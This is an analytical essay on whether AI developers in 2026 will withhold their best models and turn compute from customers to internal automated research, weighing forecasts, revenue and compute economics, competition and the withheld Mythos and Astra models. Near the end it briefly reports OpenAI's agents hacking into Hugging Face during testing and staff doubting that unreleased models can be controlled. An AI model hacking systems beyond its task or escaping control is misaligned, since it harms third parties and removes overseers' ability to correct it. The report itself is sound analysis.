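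The group raised its estimate of the pace of progress during 2026. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August the group's estimate was 70% to 90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. This conclusion relied on an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

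The November update says all its authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. If the forecast is right, developers will have to choose between research and customers within about a year, while still owing money on compute contracts that run to 2030 and beyond.

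Other forecasters treat AI progress as dependent on funding. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* considers how much economic value AI would have to promise to justify continued investment in compute. In one scenario in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, private funding for huge new training facilities dries up because AI is slow to transform the economy and political tensions make investors cautious. The AI Futures Project's model leaves out this effect of disappointing commercial results on how much compute developers can obtain.

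## The view that customers become dispensable

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest early argument that developers will turn away from customers. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published it in April 2025, a few months before Field and colleagues began their interviews. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue that AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, so the best use of a strong model is to do their jobs. By keeping the model to itself, a developer would avoid helping competitors and would be able to extend its lead, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. Revenue from customers "may quickly pale in comparison" with what the developer could gain by using the model internally, and some models might never go on sale.

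Scarce compute strengthens the argument because chips serving customers cannot also run research, a point raised in ten of the 25 interviews. If all of this holds, selling the best model eventually costs a developer more than it earns.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence of such a shift. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a system that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. None of these past examples shows a developer giving up sales to do more research. OpenAI used the early version of Voice Engine for safety research, and it later sold GPT-4 at a loss. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to build superintelligence as its only product, is a closer match. Stix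 and colleagues infer that it will keep every earlier system to itself.

### Scarce researchers and scarce chips

Stix and colleagues imagine a developer going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. They cite OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, whose median estimate for when his own job would be fully automated was 2029. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) make a similar argument and call the advantages of automating scarce expertise "too valuable to forego". They note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

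But researchers are valuable to a developer partly because they are scarce, and a developer with millions of automated ones would have plenty. It would then be short of compute to test their ideas, as in Dean's forecast for *AI 2027*.

A developer can also run the same model for itself and for customers, whereas a human researcher can do only one job at a time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that OpenAI sells Ultrafast mode, a faster version of GPT-5.6, to the trading firm Jane Street and also uses it internally, where Patel thinks it is worth more. The value of automated researchers is therefore a reason for a developer to use its best model internally, but not a reason to stop selling it unless serving customers uses chips that research needs.

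In any given month, serving customers leaves fewer chips for research, because a developer has a fixed number of chips. But over a year or more, its sales help determine how many chips it has. In the base case used earlier, a gigawatt serving customers earns $50 billion a year, and renting a gigawatt costs $12 billion. A developer that moves one gigawatt from customers to research this year therefore gives up enough money to rent about four for research next year. Four gigawatts would not produce four times the progress if research has diminishing returns, but the developer would still need a strong reason to move the gigawatt now rather than wait.

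A developer might have a reason to stop serving customers and use its chips for research if chips were very expensive or unavailable. At the highest short-notice price, $50 billion per gigawatt, a year of sales pays for only one gigawatt of research, so the developer gains nothing by selling first and doing the research later. It might also have a reason to stop if research were moving so fast that it would lose most of the benefit by waiting a year.

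### Competitors and the value of a lead

Selling a model can help competitors, who can use it for their own research or distil it into a cheaper model. This was the most common argument for withholding models in Field and colleagues' interviews. Competitors can also be large customers. Patel mentioned a rumour that Meta once provided as much as 10% of Anthropic's business.

A developer can limit this help without giving up all its customers by refusing to sell to competitors or blocking the uses that would help them most. Patel complained that Anthropic had blocked customers from using Mythos to make AI models run more efficiently. Competitors may find ways around such restrictions, but even withholding a model does little to slow competitors that can buy a similar one elsewhere or already have one.

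Stix and colleagues expect a "winner takes all" contest, in which the leading developer can pull further ahead. They support this partly by quoting the *International AI Safety Report* on the economics of GPT-4, which cost an estimated $40 million to train but only a few cents per query to run. A leading developer could therefore serve many users cheaply and capture a large market. That advantage comes from selling, so a developer that withheld its models could win only if its research lead grew without customers' money.

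Patel saw accelerating progress as one reason why Anthropic might keep its best model six months ahead of what it sells. The faster progress is, the larger the difference in ability that a six-month lead represents. At twice the former pace, for example, six months bring as much progress as a year used to.

A competitor six months behind will soon have a model that speeds up its own research too. The leader's advantage in ability could then grow even if its lead stayed at six months. The lead would lengthen only if the leader's better models sped up its research by more than competitors' models did theirs. The developer also earns nothing from a lead until it sells something better than its competitors offer or finds another way to profit from it.

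### When a gigawatt is worth more in research

For each gigawatt, a developer can compare what customers would pay this year with the future profit it would gain from research. Let r be the revenue from using one more gigawatt for customers. Let G₁ be the extra profit that the same gigawatt of research would bring after one year, G₂ the extra profit after two years, and so on. If d is the rate at which the developer discounts future money, the gigawatt should go to research when:

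G₁/(1 + d) + G₂/(1 + d)² + … > r

The developer pays rent on the gigawatt either way, so the rent does not affect the comparison. If turning customers away also loses their business in later years, that loss must be added to r.

Whether research is worth more than serving customers depends heavily on the discount rate. Suppose a gigawatt of research adds $100 billion of profit three years later. At a discount rate of 20%, that profit is worth about $58 billion today, more than the $50 billion customers would pay. At 30% it is worth about $46 billion, so the developer should serve the customers instead.

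The comparison also changes as the developer moves more chips. In the table below, the revenue figures come from the earlier example of falling returns to sales, and the research values are invented to illustrate the effect. All figures are in today's money.

| Gigawatt | Revenue from customers | Value in research before automation | Value in research after automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60bn | $90bn | $135bn |
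| Second | $40bn | $70bn | $105bn |
| Third | $20bn | $50bn | $75bn |
| Fourth | $0 | $30bn | $45bn |
| Fifth | $0 | $10bn | $15bn |

Before automation, a developer with 5 gigawatts does best by using 2 for customers and 3 for research. Automation then makes research 50% more valuable. A fourth gigawatt of research is now worth $45 billion, more than the $40 billion that the second gigawatt earns from customers, so the developer moves that gigawatt to research. The share of capacity serving customers falls from 40% to 20%.

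The developer should still sell the last gigawatt to customers, which earns $60 billion, because it would be worth $15 billion in research. Automation would have to make research more than six times as valuable as before to justify dropping those customers. In general, a developer that cuts its sales keeps the customers who pay most, while each extra gigawatt of research usually adds less than the one before. It would stop selling entirely only if research became valuable enough to outweigh both effects.

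Selling the best model has the further drawback of helping competitors, which could be enough to make the developer decide against it. But the developer could avoid much of this problem by serving the same customers with an older model.

### Patel's evidence that the shift has begun

Patel called the prediction that developers will sell a shrinking share of their compute "very non-consensus". In Patel's example, a developer earns $30 million to $40 million in revenue per megawatt and uses 40% of its compute to serve customers. If revenue rises to $60 million or $70 million per megawatt, the developer could keep the same split and return the extra profit to shareholders. Patel thinks the executives and boards of OpenAI and Anthropic would rather spend it on building more capable AI.

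If revenue per megawatt rises, a developer could earn as much while using less of its compute for customers. At $35 million per megawatt, a developer with 5 gigawatts earns $70 billion by using 2 gigawatts to serve customers. At $65 million per megawatt, it could earn the same amount with about 1.1 gigawatts, or 22% of its compute.

How much a developer would sell depends on its aims. If revenue per megawatt rises, a developer that wants the most profit has a reason to sell more, unless the value of research rises even faster. A developer that wants to do as much research as it can afford would sell less, because it could pay its bills with fewer chips serving customers. Patel's prediction fits the second aim, but a developer with that aim still needs customers.

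Patel cited Anthropic's slower growth as evidence that it was already moving chips to research. The company was no longer adding $25 billion a month in annualised revenue. Later figures confirm the slowdown. Blodget (2026) estimated in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that monthly revenue barely grew between July and September. According to Nolan, quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%.

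The company's spending also appears to support Patel's view. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, up from $5.6 billion in the second. Spending rose by about 75%, while revenue rose by less than 50%. If each dollar of compute used for customers had kept earning the same revenue, the share of spending used for customers would have fallen by almost a fifth, for instance from 40% to 33%.

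But about half of the third-quarter spending went on expensive short-term compute. Suppose Anthropic paid twice the usual price for this compute and had bought none in the second quarter. Its $10 billion would have bought only as much as $7.5 billion at the usual price. Its capacity would have grown by about a third, more slowly than its revenue, and the share of capacity serving customers would have risen. With the other assumptions unchanged, that share would have fallen only if short-term compute cost less than about 1.6 times the usual price. Patel reported that SpaceX was charging $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, against a normal price of $10 million to $15 million, so Anthropic may well have paid more than 1.6 times the usual price.

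Weaker demand could also explain the slowdown. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that companies were questioning what they spent on AI. It cited a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thought demand for Anthropic's products might be close to saturation. But OpenAI's revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, so demand was not weak everywhere. Some customers may have preferred OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer quarter, and concerns about how Anthropic's Fable model retains data.

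A third possibility is that revenue per megawatt had stalled because developers were withholding their best models from customers, even if the share of compute serving customers had not changed. Withheld models are not necessarily used for research, either. In August, Patel said that OpenAI was not yet using its withheld Astra model widely even inside the company.

Anthropic's revenue then surged in October, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026), although the company warned that growth might slow sharply. Annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of the month, up from an average of about $68 billion in the third quarter. Mowshowitz had expected growth to pick up. The surge makes a lasting fall in demand less likely, but it does not rule out Patel's explanation, because Anthropic could have added enough chips to expand both research and sales. An estimate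 of how much compute went to customers in the second half of the year, like the one Downing reports for the first half, would test Patel's claim much better than revenue growth does.

### Paying for research before it pays off

Even if research is worth more than sales in the long run, a developer has to pay for its chips now. Suppose it moves one gigawatt from customers to research, giving up $50 billion a year, and the first extra profit arrives after three years. By then it has given up $150 billion, slightly more than the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available at the end of September. Few companies could cover such a gap from their reserves. Williams found that at the end of June only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves than Anthropic.

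The comparison above treats money now and money later as interchangeable at the discount rate, which is true only if a developer can borrow against its expected gains. If it can't, a dollar of revenue today is worth more than a dollar, because the developer may need it to pay a bill. Multiplying r by a number m accounts for this, where m is close to 1 for a developer with plenty of cash and much higher for one that might miss a payment. The case for dropping customers is therefore strongest for a developer with large reserves or a rich parent company, and weakest for an independent developer that has committed to growing quickly.

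Anthropic has large reserves and large commitments. Its customers can leave at any time, but it must still pay for the compute it has ordered, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Williams estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. Better research might eventually bring in that much, but many of the payments are due before anyone can know whether it will.

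Lenders and shareholders may also value future research less than the developer does. A developer that is confident in automated research might discount the expected gains at 20%, while investors who doubt it might use 30%. That difference is enough to reverse the decision in the earlier example. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised a similar problem. If a developer moved another 2 of its 20 gigawatts of computing capacity to training, and each gigawatt could earn $100 billion from customers, investors would see it turn down $200 billion of revenue.

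Investors noticed Anthropic's slowdown. After the company presented its results to potential shareholders in October, some expected it to restrain its target valuation, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*. If Patel is right about the cause of the slowdown, these investors were penalising the company for putting research ahead of sales. The listing still raised $81.3 billion.

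Shareholders would find it hard to force Anthropic to serve more customers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust with no financial stake can appoint most of the board. But investors can refuse to buy new shares or lend more money, and Anthropic may need both to pay for the compute it has ordered.

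## The view that sales to the wider economy become more important

The case for dropping customers depends on the assumption that automation will make research much more valuable while customers pay little more than before. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute that assumption in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. They accept that using AI only to automate research and development (R&D) would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth, but they expect the same technology to be worth more in ordinary jobs, even after AI exceeds human performance at every task.

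Their essay covers research in all fields and does not address whether a developer could stop selling, but it is relevant because it discusses where the paying work will be.

### How much growth comes from research

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 percentage points of that to private firms' spending on R&D. Drawing on work by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research added about as much again, and conclude that R&D produced about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving each worker more and better equipment (capital deepening). Much of the rest came from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

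They then compare elasticities, which measure how much output rises when an input rises by 1%. The elasticity for labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour produces about 6% more output. They put the elasticity for R&D at about a fifth of that, so 10% more R&D produces about 1.2% more output. An influential 2020 paper by Bloom and colleagues assumes that R&D causes all the growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain. Even under that assumption, its estimates imply an elasticity for R&D of only about 0.3, half that of labour.

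Erdil and Barnett estimate that the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If workers receive 60% of that, they earn $18 trillion. If AI developers captured 1% of those earnings, they would take in $180 billion a year, more than the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### What a researcher's job requires

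Erdil and Barnett also reject the idea that AI will automate science before everything else. They took 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists, and judged which ones a model could do by abstract reasoning alone, including writing and coding. Only six qualified, including one of the five most important. The tasks that didn't qualify included preparing tissue samples, operating laboratory equipment and directing studies. They found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations.

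An AI system that fully replaced a researcher would have to use ordinary software, coordinate with colleagues, manage long projects and handle physical equipment. Such a system could also do most other jobs. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to replace many ordinary workers before it fully replaces researchers. They advise developers that agents for routine office work will be more profitable than models that only help scientists.

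### Why withholding becomes more expensive

If Erdil and Barnett are right, the abilities that make a model valuable for a developer's own work also raise what customers would pay for it. A model that can run a research project for a week without help could probably also prepare a company's accounts or manage its orders. A developer that keeps such a model to itself gains more than it would with a less capable one, but it also gives up more revenue.

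In the earlier example of a developer with 5 gigawatts, automation made research more valuable and left revenue unchanged. The result is different if revenue also rises:

| Case | Gigawatts for customers | Gigawatts for research |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2 | 3 |
| Research worth 50% more, revenue unchanged | 1 | 4 |
| Research and revenue both worth 50% more | 2 | 3 |
| Research worth 50% more, and each of the first three gigawatts earns at least $80bn from customers | 3 | 2 |

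The last case is closest to what Erdil and Barnett expect. A model that can do many more kinds of work brings in new customers, so a developer can sell more compute before running out of people willing to pay well for it. In the original example, the third gigawatt earned only $20 billion. If new industries raised that to $80 billion, the developer would serve more customers than it did before automation, even though its research also became more valuable.

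### Trading with people who know other fields

An AI developer knows much less about medicine, law or manufacturing than it does about AI. Even if its models could eventually learn these fields, it might earn more by selling to hospitals, law firms and factories than by trying to replace them. These customers already have the records, licences and experienced staff, and they know which mistakes are serious.

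*ai value chain*, a blog post by the AI company Shisa, which has its own products to sell, cites a June 2026 example from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Bridgewater tested the best available models on document-analysis tasks that its investors consider trivial, and the models scored about 50%. Its staff evidently had knowledge of the work that the models lacked. Newer models may close that gap, but someone at Bridgewater would still have to judge whether they had.

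Developers already pay to learn what their customers know. The podcast Barely Possible reported that Google was hiring hundreds of engineers to help customers put AI agents to work, as OpenAI and Anthropic had already done. Some customers want to do this work themselves. Evans (2026) noted in a technology newsletter that the law firm Kirkland & Ellis plans to spend $500 million on its own legal AI tools so that it does not depend on the same ones as its competitors. The firm will remain a customer if it builds these tools on a developer's model, but the developer will earn nothing if the firm uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

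A stronger version of this argument is that models can become good at other industries' work only by doing it and learning from their mistakes. If so, customers would supply problems and corrections as well as money. A developer that withheld its models from customers might make rapid progress in AI research, where it can write and grade its own tests, but fall behind almost everywhere else.

The argument is weakest in software, which developers know as well as their customers do. Shisa's post describes how Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf's access to its Claude models in mid-2025. Windsurf was in talks to sell itself to OpenAI, and Anthropic was promoting a rival coding product, Claude Code. A developer may prefer to compete with its customers in a field it understands, but it still needs buyers for its own product.

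### Losing customers to competitors

A developer that withholds its best model also risks losing customers to a competitor that sells a better one. Suppose two developers each have 5 gigawatts, use 2 of them to serve customers and earn $100 billion a year. One then withholds its best model, and half its business moves to the other:

| | Developer that withholds | Developer that sells |
|---|---|---|
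| Compute serving customers | 1 GW | 3 GW |
| Compute for research | 4 GW | 2 GW |
| Revenue | $50bn | $150bn |
| Compute that revenue could rent next year, at $12bn per GW | 4.2 GW | 12.5 GW |

The developer that withholds its model has twice as much research compute as its competitor this year, but the competitor can afford three times as much compute next year. Withholding is the better choice only if one year of extra research puts the developer far enough ahead to make up for having less compute next year, or if investors cover the difference.

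Ben Thompson makes a similar argument in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, written after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026. He saw commercial reasons for the restriction, since Anthropic was short of chips and wanted to stop competitors from distilling the model. But he expected developers with the best products to win the most users and use the revenue from them to outbid others for compute. He was less sure about this if more compute is itself what makes the products better.

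Sources disagree about how quickly customers would leave a developer that fell behind. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *unit economics vs the singularity* argues that customers can change AI suppliers cheaply, so a developer without the cheapest models must keep offering the best ones. In *Anthropic* (2026), the research firm PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but says Claude Code is so deeply built into customers' software and compliance systems that a better model alone will not make them leave.

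Sales in the second half of 2026 fit the essay's view somewhat better. New models and what The Straits Times called "aggressive price cuts" helped OpenAI grow in the third quarter while Anthropic slowed. The Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp reported that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled from the previous quarter. Anthropic's revenue then surged in October, while OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). New spending seems to move between suppliers within months, though these figures do not show whether the same customers moved back and forth.

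A developer that withholds its best model loses customers as a result only if a competitor sells something better than the models it still offers. This may be why OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing while they withheld their strongest models. If every leading developer withheld its best model, none would gain the others' customers. But each could then win business by selling first, and so could Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

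### How much of the value developers would receive

Erdil and Barnett's elasticities measure what the whole economy gains, not what a developer earns. By their figures, labour's elasticity is five times that of R&D, but the economy spends 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. An extra dollar spent on labour would therefore raise output by up to four times as much in research as elsewhere, so research might be the best use of the first AI workers for society.

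Erdil and Barnett reply that a company that pays for research receives only a small part of the benefit, because other firms copy its discoveries or build on them. That gives companies less reason to use AI for research and more reason to use it for ordinary work. The argument is convincing about most companies, but less so about a frontier developer. Withholding a model partly serves to stop competitors from sharing the benefit, so a developer that keeps its methods secret may receive much more of the value of its research than an ordinary firm does.

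Developers may also receive little of the value of ordinary work. *unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if distilled models perform almost as well as the originals, competition will push prices down to the cost of the compute that runs them. Buyers would keep nearly all the benefit. In the earlier formula, r would fall to c and the break-even share would rise to 100%. Even a developer that sold all its compute would earn nothing to pay for research.

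Prices have not fallen that far. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. The figure rose to nearly 60 cents in the third quarter, in large part because of expensive short-term compute. Parekh expects OpenAI to set its prices to undercut Anthropic's margin. That can hurt both companies. OpenAI won more business in the third quarter but still made a larger loss.

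Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that the same competition could instead discourage developers from selling access to their best models. It says five to seven developers may soon be close to the frontier, which would lower the price any of them can charge for access. A developer with a narrow lead might then do better to keep its best model and sell products built with it. The article concedes that this would probably destroy revenue from model access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has disavowed the idea. *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)* also expects developers to consider using their models themselves, because many buyers would rather pay much less for a slightly weaker model.

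Low prices for model access give a developer a reason to sell its own products instead, but it still needs revenue from customers to pay for its chips. If its margins are thin, it has to sell more to cover the same chip costs.

### Whether AI research comes first

Erdil and Barnett's evidence about researchers' jobs applies less well to AI research than to medicine. AI researchers form hypotheses, write code and run experiments on computers, with no lab work such as preparing tissue samples, and a developer can often test the results automatically.

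AI may also take over AI research early for other reasons. AI researchers are paid so much that replacing them is worthwhile even with a model that is expensive to run. Errors matter less in their work than in a job like surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many failed experiments. Few regulations require a human to do the research. Developers also understand this job better than any other and have years of their own code and experiments to train models on.

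If AI research is automated several years before models can do most other work, a developer that withholds its models will lose much less revenue during those years, because many of the customers Erdil and Barnett have in mind will not exist yet. If the gap is only a few months, withholding them will soon mean giving up a much larger market. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 does not settle how long the gap will be, because it does not show how long other industries will take to adopt AI.

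The gap is likely to vary between jobs. Customer support, bookkeeping and much office work are as digital as AI research, and a model that could manage research projects could probably do many of these jobs soon afterwards. Automating nursing and construction would also require capable robots, and law and medicine have rules about who may practise. A developer could therefore have many new customers when its research is automated, but far fewer than Erdil and Barnett's figures for all labour suggest.

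Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research alone would speed up progress dramatically, because research requires both ideas and compute for experiments. If they are right, a developer that gave up its customers would gain less than it hoped. But the historical data they rely on come from an economy in which researchers were scarce and took decades to train. Research might contribute much more to growth if a developer could run millions of automated researchers.

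### What the revenue growth of 2025 and 2026 shows

According to Parekh, Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 31-fold, from $376 million at the start of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, its models took over more of the company's own research and engineering. This supports the claim that models' value to customers rises along with their value inside the company, at least up to the abilities models had in 2026.

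Growth in coding revenue is weak evidence that sales will come from the whole economy, because it shows little about what hospitals or manufacturers will pay. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Anthropic's lead to Claude Code. PitchBook puts the product's share of the market for coding at large companies at 54% and warns that Anthropic's dependence on coding is a risk. Software is also the field closest to an AI developer's own research, so one would expect the same model to be valuable there to both the developer and its customers.

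Many businesses have yet to see much benefit from AI. *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper by the economist Servaas Storm that is critical of the AI industry, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Australia and Germany. About 80% of those using generative AI reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of that period came before the agents that drove the growth of 2026, and firms often need time to reorganise their work around a new technology. But customers who see no benefit may stop paying. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's latest quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below the company's projections.

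## The view that developers will sell weaker models and keep the best

A developer that is far enough ahead of its competitors may be able to reserve its best model for its own research and still keep much of its income from customers. It can sell an older model, or a cheaper one distilled from its best, without giving competitors access to the strongest one.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) says that a single project, formed by merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), would not need to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors. In the comments, a reader named Oscar objected that a project with a big lead could charge far more than its models cost to run, and so would have a strong reason to sell them. A co-author replied that the project could earn this money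 by selling weaker models at a large markup while using its most advanced ones to extend its lead. Oscar accepted this but pointed out that the project would still give up revenue by not selling its latest model. The value of keeping the model might outweigh that loss.

They also discussed a world with five equally advanced projects, in which Oscar thought that perhaps nobody would sell. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling. A project that is the only seller makes $100 million, but if several sell, competition pushes prices down to running costs and each loses its $10 million. Every project would therefore prefer no sellers to several. The author doubted that this could last, because any project could start selling at any time and none could rely on investment forever. Oscar also came to think it unlikely, partly because the first seller may keep its customers after others catch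 up, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The argument is weaker still for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have already paid to set up their sales.

### What a developer gains by selling a weaker model

A developer can use its best model for research even while selling it, so the benefits of selling only a weaker one, apart from safety, lie in competition and computing needs. Competitors cannot use or copy the best model if it isn't sold, and a smaller model needs fewer chips to serve the same customers.

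Selling a weaker model to save chips is worthwhile only when chips are expensive. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year by running its best model for customers on 2 gigawatts. A distilled model could do the same amount of work on half a gigawatt, but customers would pay only 60% as much for it. Switching to the distilled model would therefore lose the developer $40 billion a year and free 1.5 gigawatts for research. At the usual rent of $12 billion per gigawatt, the developer could keep selling its best model and rent the extra 1.5 gigawatts for $18 billion. At the highest short-notice price of $50 billion per gigawatt, renting them would cost $75 billion, so switching would be cheaper.

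Big Technology suggested that developers with a narrow lead might withhold their best models, but it expects a developer with a long lead to sell them at a high markup. That prediction is based only on what would earn the most from customers. Forethought's author also counted the best model's value to the developer's own research. If a developer thinks that value is high enough, it might withhold the model even with a long lead.

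### How long the lead has to be

A developer's lead can be measured as the time competitors need to match its best model. If the developer holds each new model back for some months, the model it sells is ahead of competitors' by its lead minus those months:

| Lead | Developer holds its best model back for | Competitors hold theirs back for | Model on sale, compared with competitors' |
|---|---|---|---|
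| 8 months | 6 months | 0 | 2 months ahead |
| 8 months | 9 months | 0 | 1 month behind |
| 3 months | 2 months | 0 | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0 | 3 months behind |
| 3 months | 6 months | 6 months | 3 months ahead |

A developer with an eight-month lead can therefore hold its best model back for six months and still sell the best product on the market. A developer with a three-month lead can do this only if its competitors hold their best models back too.

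A developer whose product falls a month behind will not lose all its customers, but it may have to lower its prices. Open-weight models limit how far behind it can fall and still find buyers. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, told Axios in June 2026 that some open models were already "as good without the price tag".

The lead can also change while the developer withholds its model. Suppose a developer starts eight months ahead and its best model lets it progress 25% faster than its competitors. After a year it is 11 months ahead, so it can hold models back for nine months and still sell one that is two months ahead of its competitors' models. If competitors instead gain three months on it, its lead shrinks to five months, and it can hold models back for only three months to keep the same two-month advantage.

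Estimates of Anthropic's lead in 2026 depend on the competitor. eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, relays the company's June estimate that many other developers might have models like its Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI was much closer, as it was already finalising a similar model when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) rated GLM 5.3, a freely available model, as equal to Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced two months earlier, though this was the writer's opinion, not a test result. By any of these estimates, Anthropic could hold a model back for months at most before a competitor offered one as good.

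### What developers withheld in 2026

Until 2026, developers rarely withheld a finished model over safety. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* describes Mythos Preview as the first major language model since OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 whose developer delayed general release for fear of disrupting society. Several more cases followed within months:

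| Model | What most customers could not buy | Period | Reason the developer or its staff gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview | The whole model | From 7 April, with a comparable model on sale from 9 June | Its hacking ability |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Abilities in areas such as hacking and biology | From 9 June | Misuse |
| OpenAI's Astra | The whole model, then its strongest hacking abilities | About 10 August to 3 September for the whole model | Possibly "critical" hacking ability |
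| Anthropic's "Model 2" | The whole model | Disclosed 14 August, with no plan to release it | An exploratory version |
| Unreleased models at both companies | The whole models | Reported 24 November, with no end date | Staff doubt that anyone can control them |

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these organisations would use the model to find and fix security flaws, and Anthropic would cover up to $100 million of their usage. The company planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model before selling models like Mythos widely, according to a statement Willison quotes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*.

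Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for selected organisations. Both are the same underlying model, but separate AI systems check requests to Fable and pass those about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, so most customers could buy nearly everything the best released model could do. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Fortune (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026) that the company was releasing Fable because it was more confident in its safeguards.

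Three days after the launch, Anthropic took both models offline because of a US export-control order (Fortune, 2026), and they did not return until 1 July. Most customers could therefore buy a Mythos-class model for only about four days of the second quarter. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was still almost two and a half times the previous quarter's. Probably little of this growth came from the selected organisations' use of Mythos Preview, and much more came from the older Opus models. According to PitchBook, Opus 4.8 was ahead of its competitors in independent coding tests. For one quarter, then, Anthropic was in the position that Forethought's author described, with a second-best model good enough to sell well.

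Withholding Mythos may have lost Anthropic little revenue, partly because the company was short of chips. When Fable launched, Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until the company had more capacity. If customers of older models were already using all the chips set aside for sales, offering Mythos Preview to everyone in April would have added less revenue than its price suggests.

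Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens of output, a token being a word or part of a word. Fable 5 cost $50, twice as much as the Opus models, according to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. By November, both Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40, according to Parekh. Some of the drop may be because the models became cheaper to run. But if a developer can charge the highest price for a new model for only a few months, a developer that delays selling it permanently loses the most profitable sales.

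Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by about $7 billion in the second quarter and by only $5.4 billion in the third, when Fable, its best released model, was on sale throughout. Selling that model evidently did not guarantee faster growth. OpenAI had better models by the third quarter and was cutting its prices, so the comparison cannot show how much revenue Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos Preview in the spring.

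OpenAI withheld Astra for a much shorter time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported the delay on 10 August and linked it to OpenAI's agents hacking into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached the level it classes as critical. Sam Altman suggested that abilities were advancing faster than safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported, but initially limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

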